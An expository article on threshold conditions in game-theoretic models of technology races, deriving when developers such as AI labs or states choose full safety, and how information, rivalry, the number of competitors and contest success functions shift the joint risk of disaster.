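# Threshold conditions in game models of technology races

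## What a race model contains and what a threshold condition claims

A technology race is a contest in which several developers, which may be firms, laboratories or states, work towards the same technology and the first to get there gains more than the rest. A developer can often speed up by leaving out precautions, for instance by testing less or releasing sooner. A failure that hurts every developer, including those that took care, is a harder case than one that hurts only the developer that caused it, which would be an ordinary business risk.

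Economists and others study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They specify what each developer can do, how likely each is to win and what each outcome is worth, then work out which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer tends to change when a parameter passes a certain value. For example, developers in a model may race while a disaster is unlikely and hold back once it is likely enough. A threshold condition is the inequality that marks this point. The parameter can also be something other than the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

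### The parts of a model

Each developer starts with a capability, which is how fast or how well it can build the technology before it makes any choice about safety. When capabilities differ, the more capable developer is the leader, the other is the laggard, and the difference between their capabilities is the capability gap.

Each developer then picks a safety level, the probability that its technology causes no disaster if that developer wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. They give a pausing state a safety level of 1 and a racing state a level of 0.85, so a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Safety slows a developer down, which they describe as a "tax on capability".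 Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model the same trade-off as a budget that each firm splits between speed and safety.

A success function turns developers' capabilities and safety choices into each developer's probability of winning. Its decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises that probability. The function can be sharp, so that whoever is slightly ahead always wins, or gradual, so that a developer who is behind still has a fair chance.

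Rivalry is how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely in its place. Some papers call it enmity and write it as e, while others call it the winner's advantage and write it as W. When rivalry is zero, a developer does not mind who wins.

A model must also specify who can cause the shared disaster, who suffers from it and how bad it is compared with losing. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from disaster exceed the value of a safe win, since a state may well prefer defeat to ruin. The joint risk is the probability that the race ends in a disaster that harms all developers. Models that run over time replace this single probability with a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened.

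Solving the model starts with finding each developer's best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff when the rival's choice is held fixed. A choice that is best whatever the rival does is called dominant. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which every developer is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its own choice alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

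### From patent races to shared disaster

These models grew out of the economics of patent races. One of the earliest is Loury's, in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). As Vickers describes it in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), each firm fixes its research effort once, at the start. The winner collects a prize, the losers get nothing, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the total effort. When more firms compete, each does less research, but the total rises. Vickers remarked that this is not properly a race, because past effort does not affect today's chance of discovery and so nobody can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let that chance grow with experience. They found that an arbitrarily small head start can drive the rival out, provided the rival cannot leapfrog the leader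 and research would lose money if both firms continued until the discovery. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players compete to reach a finishing line, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows.

In a patent race, a firm's worst outcome is to spend its money and lose. The loser has no reason to care how carefully the winner worked. If the race can cause a shared disaster, the winner's haste can ruin the loser as well, so a developer may prefer a lower chance of winning if the race as a whole becomes safer. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, returned to the subject more than forty years later and added this shared risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the most advanced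 technology generate a hazard common to both firms and ask how far the firms push that technology before they stop.

### An example: careful or hasty

Two developers of equal capability each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or hasty. The payoffs follow *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to both, whoever caused it. The rivalry parameter e lies between 0 and 1. Only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, which happens with probability d if the winner was hasty and never if the winner was careful.

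Two developers who choose alike each win half the time. A hasty developer beats a careful one with probability q, which lies between ½ and 1. These numbers are the whole success function of the example. The expected payoffs to one developer are then:

| Own choice | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 − e/2 | (1 − q) + q(1 − d)(1 − e) |
| Hasty | q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e) | (1 − d)(1 − e/2) |

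In the bottom left entry, a hasty developer faces a careful one. The hasty developer wins with probability q, and its win is safe with probability 1 − d, which contributes q(1 − d). The careful rival wins with probability 1 − q, and its win is always safe and worth 1 − e.

Suppose the rival is careful. Being careful too is a best response when

1 − e/2 ≥ q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e).

The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − e + qe − qd, so the condition becomes qd ≥ e(q − ½), or

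d ≥ e(1 − 1/(2q)).

Both developers face the same inequality, so both being careful is an equilibrium exactly when that inequality holds. We call this value of d the careful-rival threshold.

Now suppose the rival is hasty. Being careful is a best response when

(1 − q) + q(1 − d)(1 − e) ≥ (1 − d)(1 − e/2).

Collecting the terms in 1 − d gives (1 − q)d ≥ (1 − d)e(q − ½), and solving for d gives

d ≥ e(q − ½) / ((1 − q) + e(q − ½)).

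Call this the hasty-rival threshold. With e = 1 and q = 0.8, the careful-rival threshold is 0.375 and the hasty-rival threshold is 0.6.

It takes more danger to make a developer careful when its rival is hasty, because its restraint then does less to prevent disaster. Giving up haste lowers its chance of winning by q − ½ in either case, from q to ½ against a careful rival and from ½ to 1 − q against a hasty one. Against a careful rival, restraint also lowers the probability of disaster from qd to zero. Against a hasty rival, it lowers that probability only from d to qd, a reduction of (1 − q)d, because the hasty rival now wins more often. This difference is slightly offset because losing to a hasty rival does the developer no extra harm when that rival's win ends in disaster anyway. The offset is too small to close the gap for any e between 0 and 1, so the threshold stays higher against a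 hasty rival than against a careful one (at e = 0 both thresholds are zero).

Three values of d show what happens on either side of the thresholds, again with e = 1 and q = 0.8:

| d | Careful against careful | Hasty against careful | Careful against hasty | Hasty against hasty | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Both hasty |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Both careful, or both hasty |
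| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Both careful |

At d = 0.3 haste is dominant, and each developer gets 0.35 instead of the 0.5 that mutual care would give. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player's best choice makes both worse off. At d = 0.7 care is dominant. At d = 0.5 neither choice is dominant, and each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do. One careful and one hasty developer never form an equilibrium here, because d would have to be at or below the careful-rival threshold and at or above the hasty-rival threshold, which is the higher of the two.

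Both thresholds depend on the other parameters. If rivalry is halved to e = 0.5, they fall to about 0.19 and 0.43. If e stays at 1 but haste adds less speed (q = 0.6), they fall to about 0.17 and 0.2, and the range where both equilibria exist almost disappears.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

A necessary condition must hold for a stated outcome to occur in the model, and a sufficient condition guarantees that outcome. Both terms are meaningful only when the outcome is specified, and it is easy to specify the wrong one when the model has two equilibria.

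In the example, d ≥ 0.375 is necessary and sufficient for careful play to be an equilibrium. It is necessary but not sufficient for careful play to be the only equilibrium, because mutual haste is also an equilibrium at, for example, d = 0.5. The stricter condition d > 0.6 guarantees that careful play is the only equilibrium, but it is not necessary for careful play to be an equilibrium. At exactly d = 0.6, a developer facing a hasty rival is indifferent between care and haste, so mutual haste is still an equilibrium.

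Restraint becomes possible at a danger level of 0.375, but it isn't guaranteed there, because developers may stay stuck in mutual haste up to 0.6.

Roussel and colleagues compute the same pair of thresholds for each of their two states. A "cooperation threshold" applies when the rival pauses and a "unilateral break threshold" when the rival races. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three bands in a game that runs over time in their second paper of 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, technology creates a hazard only above a safety limit, which rises over time. They compare a racing pattern, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with a pacing pattern, in which firms that are tied and exactly at the safety limit advance only as fast as the limit does. Only racing is an equilibrium at a low hazard, both patterns are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is at a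 high hazard.

A threshold also depends on which choices the modeller allows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyse a race of at least five rounds in which a safe move advances a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The winner takes a prize of 100 units. A winner that has made unsafe moves may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that reaches a maximum of p if all its moves were unsafe. This risk is private, so the game has no shared disaster, yet it has the same three bands. Suppose first that a player can only be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 units each, and a player who switches to unsafe play against a safe one expects 121.6(1 − p). Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium once p reaches 1 − 59/121.6, about 0.515. Two unsafe players expect 68(1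 − p) each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4, so mutual unsafe play remains an equilibrium until p exceeds 1 − 5.4/68, about 0.921.

Then they add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one opening safe and the other opening unsafe. Always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study, because a player who opens with one unsafe move and then copies a safe opponent finishes half a step ahead and takes the prize at almost no risk. At p = 0.6, which is above the old threshold of 0.515, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At p = 0.9, safe play returns through the strategy that opens safe and then copies. The 0.515 threshold is correct for the two-choice game but is not a sufficient condition for safe play in the larger one.

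### More danger, less joint risk

In the careful-or-hasty example with e = 1 and q = 0.8, both developers are hasty in equilibrium when d is below 0.375, so the winner is hasty and the joint risk equals d. When d is above 0.6, both are careful and the joint risk is zero. Between these two values, the joint risk is zero if they have settled on care and d if they have settled on haste.

A technology with d = 0.3 thus brings a joint risk of 0.3, and a technology with d = 0.7 brings none. A higher d makes each hasty win more dangerous but also makes haste less attractive. As long as both developers stay hasty, only the first effect affects the joint risk. The peak joint risk depends on which equilibrium they play in the middle band. If they are careful whenever mutual care is an equilibrium, it is just under 0.375. If they stay hasty for as long as mutual haste is an equilibrium, it is 0.6. In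 this model, a safety invention that cuts the danger of a hasty win from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore raises the joint risk from zero to 0.3.

The middle band has one more equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random between being careful and being hasty. At d = 0.5, each is careful with probability one third, and the joint risk is 0.4. This equilibrium is fragile because if one developer becomes slightly more likely to be careful, the other's best response is to be careful for certain, while a slight shift towards haste makes haste the best response.

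This assumes that the developers know d. Their choices depend on the danger they believe in, as Roussel and colleagues stress for states, while the joint risk depends on the actual danger. If two developers believe d is 0.3 when it is 0.7, both will be hasty and the joint risk will be 0.7.

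## Deriving a threshold from one developer's best choice

In the careful-or-hasty example, each developer had two choices, so comparing four payoffs was enough to find the thresholds. A developer that can pick any safety level from 0 to 1 has too many options to compare this way. Instead, modelers usually start with every developer's choice already made, lower one developer's safety level very slightly, and compare the extra chance of winning with the extra danger. Where the two balance, a small change no longer benefits that developer. Economists call this balance a first-order condition.

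In a 2013 report that became a journal article in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues applied the method to a race to build the first AI. Their model is small enough to solve by hand, and its threshold depends on what the developers know about their own and each other's capabilities.

### Capability minus safety

Each of n developers draws a capability c at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s. A developer's score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score always wins. The payoffs are the same as in the careful-or-hasty example: 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster.

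The rivalry parameter e is a ratio. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. A worse disaster therefore means a lower e. If winning is 10 units better than losing, and losing is 90 units better than disaster, e is 10/100, or 0.1.

Going from full safety to none adds exactly 1 to a developer's score, so µ measures the spread of capabilities in units of that gain. At µ = 0.5, even the weakest possible developer can catch the strongest by giving up half its safety. At µ = 5, nearly two-thirds of the gaps between two developers are too wide to close by cutting safety. Bova and colleagues interpret µ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it safe. This is a little misleading because adding the same amount to every developer's capability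 changes nobody's place in the race, so only the spread matters.

### When nobody knows any capability

Suppose first that no developer knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

All developers are then in the same position, which suggests an equilibrium in which they share one safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if its capability was less than ε below its best rival's. Capability is uniform, so it falls in a window of that width with probability ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.

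The cost arises when the developer would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Its technology is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

When µ is at least en, this expression is 1 or more. Safety cannot go above 1, so everyone chooses full safety, and a small cut from there costs at least as much as it gains. The threshold condition for full safety is thus

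µ ≥ en.

Below the threshold, the joint risk is 1 − µ/(en). With two developers and e = 1, full safety requires µ ≥ 2. At µ = 1.9, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the joint risk is 0.05. The risk grows gradually from zero as µ falls below 2, whereas it jumped in the careful-or-hasty example.

Unlike that example, this model has no middle band with two stable outcomes, because of the s in se/µ. When everyone is less careful, a win is less likely to be a safe one, so overtaking a rival is worth less and developers are less tempted to cut safety further. The condition µ ≥ en is necessary and sufficient for full safety to be an equilibrium. When it holds, there is no other equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same safety level, because at any lower common level each developer would gain by being slightly more careful than the rest.

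### Checking that a large cut does not pay either

The argument so far covers only tiny changes. Armstrong and colleagues don't check whether a developer could still gain from a large one, but in their model no large change would benefit the developer.

Let one developer cut its safety by δ while the others stay at s, and write P(δ) for its probability of winning. Its expected payoff is

(1 − e)s + P(δ)(es − δ).

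The part before the plus sign does not depend on δ. In the remaining product, a larger cut raises P(δ) and lowers es − δ. A cut larger than es can never pay, since winning would then be worth less than letting a rival win. For smaller cuts, what matters is whether P(δ) grows by a larger percentage than es − δ shrinks. For cuts up to µ, the chance of winning is

P(δ) = 1/n + δ/µ − (δ/µ)ⁿ/n.

Each further unit of δ adds less to this probability than the last, while the probability itself keeps rising, so its percentage growth falls. Each further unit also reduces es − δ by a larger percentage, so if the smallest cut in safety does not benefit the developer, no larger cut will. The same reasoning rules out large increases in safety.

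A function whose percentage growth rate keeps falling is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave curve. Here P(δ) is log-concave, and so is the product P(δ)(es − δ), which is why the point where gain and loss balance is the best choice overall. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) collects results that make log-concavity easier to check in other models. For example, a cumulative distribution is log-concave whenever its density is log-concave or falls throughout, so a modeller can often establish the property without working out P(δ).

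With n = 2, µ = 2 and e = 1, a developer at full safety expects a payoff of 0.5. Cutting its safety by 0.1 lowers this to 0.494, and cutting it by 0.5 lowers it to 0.359.

The check can fail in a related model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology, and a disaster hits everyone if the loosest player passes an unknown limit. If there is no disaster, one player wins a prize, and looser restrictions raise a player's chance of winning it. Polborn calls the first-order condition necessary, and gives a separate inequality, covering every looser choice, that is both necessary and sufficient. In a worked example, however, he takes the safest equilibrium to be the point where the first-order condition holds exactly. With five players, a prize worth a tenth of the loss from disaster, and a contest in which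 small differences in restrictions strongly affect who wins (Polborn's α = 30), his formula gives a 32% chance of disaster. But a player who loosened its restrictions by 10% from that point would raise its chance of winning, if no disaster occurred, from 20% to 81%. Its expected payoff would rise from −0.306 to −0.299, so the 32% point is not an equilibrium. The full inequality holds only when the chance of disaster is at least about 38%.

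### When each developer knows its own capability

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability x but not its rivals', so its safety level becomes a function s(x). Suppose also that scores rise with capability, so the most capable developer wins. A developer with capability x then wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are weaker. If it cuts safety by ε, the added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε times that probability.

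To find the gain, consider which rivals the cut would overtake. Stronger rivals also choose more safety, which holds their scores back, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. If s′(x) is the slope of the safety function, an extra ε of score passes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher. The best rival lies in that range with probability (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹ times its width. Multiplying by se, the value of winning instead of losing, and setting the gain equal to the cost leaves

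se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line s = kx solves this equation if ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, which gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

with s = 1 for any capability of en − e + 1 or more. Other curves also solve the equation, but all of them leave the range from 0 to 1 as x approaches zero.

With two developers and e = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so weak developers cut safety the most. A weak developer rarely wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, and a small rise in its score increases its chance of winning by a large percentage.

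Full safety now depends on a developer's own capability. Since every developer in a race may turn out to be weak, some risk remains at any finite µ. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the winner's capability gives a joint risk of

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ)

when µ is at least en − e + 1, and 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when it is smaller.

### When everyone knows every capability

With full knowledge, the race comes down to the leader and the developer ranked just behind it, the laggard. Let Δ be the capability gap between them. To beat a leader at safety level s, the laggard must choose a level just below s − Δ. Its win is then worth almost s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard prefers to lose when

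(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e.

Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's choice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the laggard's choice, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when the gap is below e. At e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions. This never causes a disaster because the laggard loses the race, but the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

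Other pairs of choices are also equilibria if the leader wins ties. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the rule gives the leader a safety level of 0.4, but a leader at 0.3 and a laggard at 0.1 are also in equilibrium. The leader would lose the race if it took more care. The laggard gets 0.15 from losing and would get less than 0.1 if it cut safety enough to win. Even at its current safety level, the laggard would be worse off winning than losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by giving the developer with the lower score some chance of winning. The game then has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, which approaches the Δ/e rule as that chance goes to zero.

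The threshold under public information is therefore Δ ≥ e, a condition on the gap that actually arises. A larger µ makes wide gaps more common but never rules out a close race. With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, the gap is below 1 in three-quarters of races, and in all of those the leader cuts safety. Averaged over all gaps, the joint risk with µ at least e is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

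For two developers this simplifies to e/µ − e²/(3µ²). If µ is below e, the joint risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

Bova and colleagues use the Δ/e rule to study a windfall clause, a commitment by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge makes the prize for winning smaller, so it acts like lower rivalry. Suppose that e = 0.5, that the winner gives away half its prize, and that developers regard money going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective rivalry and the gap at which the leader becomes fully safe both fall to about 0.31. With two developers and µ = 2, the joint risk drops from 0.23 to 0.15.

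### How information changes the joint risk

The formulas give these joint risks for two developers:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 (1/3) | 0.42 (5/12) |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In every row, the race is safest when developers don't know where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. A developer that doesn't know its position must decide whether to cut safety as if it had an average chance of winning. The developers that cut safety are those that learn they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

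Risk is zero at µ = 2 and e = 1, but this point lies exactly on the threshold µ = en, so a slightly smaller µ would bring some risk. At e = 0.5 the threshold is µ = 1, so µ could fall from 2 to 1 without bringing any risk.

Private information is safer than public information in the two rows with µ = 2, and more dangerous in the row with µ = 0.5. When µ = 0.5, capabilities are so close together that nobody with private information chooses close to full safety. Even the most capable developer possible, with x = 0.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.5/1.5, or one third. Under public information, a leader who sees a gap of 0.5 can choose full safety without falling behind, and average safety is one third, the same as the maximum under private information.

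As µ grows, the order reverses. A dangerous winner under private information requires both developers to be weak, which becomes less likely in proportion to 1/µ². Under public information the two need only be close, and the chance of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ. At e = 0.5, the formulas put the switch at µ = 5/3. More generally, for e up to about 0.62, public information is the more dangerous when

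µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e)³, where the 2013 formulas give (1 + e)². The cube must be an error, because it would move the switch to about µ = 2.42, and public information is already more dangerous than private information at µ = 2. They find more generally that the ranking of private and public information also depends on how decisive a small lead is.

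### More developers

Without information, the condition is µ ≥ en, so the threshold rises in proportion to the number of developers, n. Cutting safety by ε still raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, but the cut adds risk only if that developer wins, which happens less often with more developers. At e = 0.5 and µ = 2, going from two developers to five raises the joint risk from 0 to 0.2. Under public information, it rises from 0.23 to 0.45, because the top two developers tend to be closer in capability when there are more developers.

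With private information, adding developers has two opposing effects on risk. A developer of given capability cuts safety more when it has more rivals. At e = 0.5, the capability needed for full safety rises from 1.5 with two developers to 3 with five. But the winner is the most capable of a larger group, so it is less likely to be weak. Going from two developers to five raises the risk from 0.19 to 0.44 at µ = 2, where the first effect is larger, but lowers it from 0.030 to 0.013 at µ = 5. The two effects cancel at about µ = 3.8.

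Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments. Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, finding that two is the worst case. In his example with α = 30, the safest equilibrium has a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and, after the correction for large deviations, about 38% with five. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, the least careful player endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so extra rivals don't reduce the danger it creates for itself, but they make a small advantage less likely to win the prize. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's carelessness matters only if it wins, and each developer is less likely to win in a larger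 field.

### Which assumptions the thresholds depend on

The abstract of the journal version adds a condition to the policy lessons: "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Some of the simplifications are easy to relax.

If developers differ in rivalry, then under the no-information comparison at full safety, developer i stays fully safe if µ ≥ eᵢn, where eᵢ is its own rivalry. Every developer must meet its own condition, so the most hostile one sets the threshold. In Polborn's model, too, the player who values victory most determines which levels of restraint can last. Under public information, only the laggard's rivalry affects the threshold, so even a leader with no ill will towards a hostile laggard cuts its safety to stay ahead.

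Armstrong and colleagues assume that rivalry, e, is at most 1, which excludes developers that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. The no-information formula still works for e above 1, but the Δ/e rule does not, because it would have the leader guard against a laggard with a negative safety level. Since the laggard's safety level cannot go below zero, the leader can choose s = Δ and still win, however large e is. A developer that considers disaster far worse than any defeat has an e close to zero.

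With two developers and no information, we can assume a symmetric equilibrium, in which both choose the same safety level, without loss of generality. If one developer were less careful, it would win more often and so suffer the consequences of its carelessness more often. It would also gain less from overtaking its rival than its rival would gain from overtaking it. Both differences push the two safety levels back together. This argument does not carry over directly to races with more than two developers.

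**One simultaneous choice.** Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach the equilibrium gradually, each trimming safety a little in response to the others, but in their model everyone chooses once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about what rivals can observe, and about coordination over time, therefore do not arise. In the discussion under *AI arms race*, a forum post presenting the paper, one commenter doubted that developers become more dangerous by learning their own capability, because a laboratory may raise its safety effort sharply once its leaders come to believe that their work is dangerous. The objection has force, because a developer in the model that learns it is strong learns nothing about the danger itself and can respond only in its single choice. A model with several periods also leaves room for bargains. In *The IAEA Solution*,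 Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

**Only the winner's safety counts.** This assumption affects the numbers most. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety level and 1 − γ on the loser's. For two developers without information, in the limit where the higher score always wins, their result makes full safety an equilibrium when

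µ ≥ 2e/(1 − e(1 − γ)).

At γ = 1, this is the original condition, µ ≥ en. With two developers and e = 1, lowering γ to ½ doubles the threshold from 2 to 4. Each developer takes less care because part of that care now makes its rival's win safer, and at e = 1 a developer gets no value from a rival's win. At µ = 2, where the original model has no risk, each developer now chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the joint risk is 0.5.

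## Choosing how capability turns into a chance of winning

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In most real races, luck plays some part. A modeller can allow for luck by choosing a different success function. This choice changes the thresholds because it determines how much a small cut in safety improves a developer's chances of winning.

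### Three functions compared

Let c₁ and c₂ be the capabilities of two developers. (If precautions slow the developers down, their scores take the place of their capabilities.)

Under the rule that the highest score wins, developer 1 wins for certain if c₁ is greater than c₂, wins half the time if they are equal, and otherwise loses. The ratio form gives developer 1 a probability of winning of

c₁ᵐ / (c₁ᵐ + c₂ᵐ),

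where a larger exponent m favours the leader more strongly. The logistic form depends on the capability gap instead:

1 / (1 + exp(−(c₁ − c₂)/σ)).

Here σ measures luck, or noise. As m grows without limit, or σ shrinks to zero, both formulas approach the rule that the highest score wins.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.5. The table gives the leader's chance of winning with these values, with both capabilities doubled, and with both raised by 1.

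| Success function | 0.6 against 0.5 | 1.2 against 1.0 | 1.6 against 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio, m = 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ratio, m = 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Logistic, σ = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Logistic, σ = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Doubling both capabilities doesn't change the chances of winning under the ratio form, because the leader is still 20% ahead. It does change them under the logistic form, because the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2. Adding 1 to both capabilities instead changes the chances only under the ratio form, because the leader's percentage lead shrinks while the gap stays at 0.1.

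The doubling test separates these two formulas, but not every function of a difference from every function of a ratio. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference forms that can also be unaffected by scale.

### What the formulas assume

Gordon Tullock used the ratio form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a prize such as a government favour, and it became standard in that field. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that under this form a contestant who spends nothing is certain to lose to anyone who spends anything. It can therefore never be an equilibrium for two contestants to both spend nothing, since either could raise its chance of winning from a half to one by spending the smallest amount. With the logistic form,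 the first unit of effort brings only a modest gain, so both spending nothing can be an equilibrium if the prize is small enough or luck matters enough. Applying the ratio form to developers' effort is unsuitable for studying whether they might all stay out of a race, because it rules out that outcome from the start.

Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits battles under near-ideal conditions, with full information and no places to hide. He preferred the logistic form where information is imperfect and the winning side can tire or become distracted.

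Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, identified the general properties that lead to each formula. Both formulas require independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the contest between any two players depends only on those two. If a third developer enters the race in the table, the odds between the first two stay the same. This is doubtful if the newcomer is copying the laggard's method, because the two will then tend to succeed or fail together. The ratio form also requires that the chances of winning stay the same when every effort is multiplied by the same number, while the logistic form requires that they stay the same when the same amount is added to every effort.

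*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that the formulas can also come from assumptions about luck. Suppose each developer's result is its capability plus a random amount, and the best result wins. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the winning probabilities are logistic. If luck multiplies capability instead, a different distribution produces the ratio form. The ratio form is the logistic form applied to the logarithm of capability, with σ = 1/m.

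The ratio form can also be derived from a model of search. If developers make independent attempts and the best attempt wins, a developer's chance of winning is its share of all attempts, which is the ratio form with m = 1. This model suits a race in which capability means the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

The ratio form is poorly suited to a score of capability minus safety, because the score can be negative and the formula has no sensible meaning for negative numbers. For example, a developer with capability 0.3 and safety 0.8 has a score of −0.5. A modeller who wants the ratio form can instead let precautions slow each developer by a percentage. The logistic form works with negative scores, and Roussel and colleagues use it with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 to work out when states would pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies it to arrival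 dates, with a sensitivity fitted to an assumed speed of development.

### Decisiveness and the reward for cutting corners

Decisiveness is m in the ratio form and 1/σ in the logistic form. It matters because a developer considering a small cut in safety cares how much the cut would raise its chance of winning, which is the slope of the success function.

The slope of the logistic form is p(1 − p)/σ, where p is the probability of winning. At a tie this equals 1/(4σ), or 2.5 when σ = 0.1, so cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. The slope is the same for the leader and the laggard. In the ratio form, the slope is mp(1 − p)/c, where c is the developer's own capability, so an extra unit of capability helps the laggard more than the leader.

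To see what this does to a threshold, take two developers who know that they are equally capable, with the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues. Gain and cost are the same as in the race without information, except that a cut of ε in safety now raises the chance of winning by ε/(4σ) instead of ε/µ. They balance when se/(4σ) = ½, or

s = 2σ/e.

The threshold condition for full safety is therefore σ ≥ e/2. With e = 1, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.4 at σ = 0.2 and 0.2 at σ = 0.1. If the highest score always wins, two equal developers take no precautions. The logistic curve is log-concave, so by the argument in the previous section, developers can't gain from larger cuts to safety here either.

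Far from a tie, decisiveness has the opposite effect. If one score is 0.5 higher than the other, a cut of 0.01 by either developer raises its chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points at σ = 0.1, but by 0.35 at σ = 0.2. When luck matters more, a developer far behind has a better chance of winning and one far ahead has a greater chance of losing, so both gain more from a cut. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) makes the general point that, in contests between equals, incentives come from near ties and depend on the density of the noise there.

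The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. If luck follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the logistic one, the slope at a tie is about 12% lower. In the example with e = 1 and σ = 0.1, equal developers would then choose a safety level of 0.23 instead of 0.20. According to *Success functions in large contests* (2024), one kind of noise produces more effort than another in every contest only if it is at least as dense at every percentile.

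### Adding luck to the original race

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic form in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Their basic version, which has two states, differs from the original only in that the state with the higher score is no longer certain to win. Their decisiveness parameter m is 1/σ, not the exponent of the ratio form. As m grows without limit, the basic version becomes the original model.

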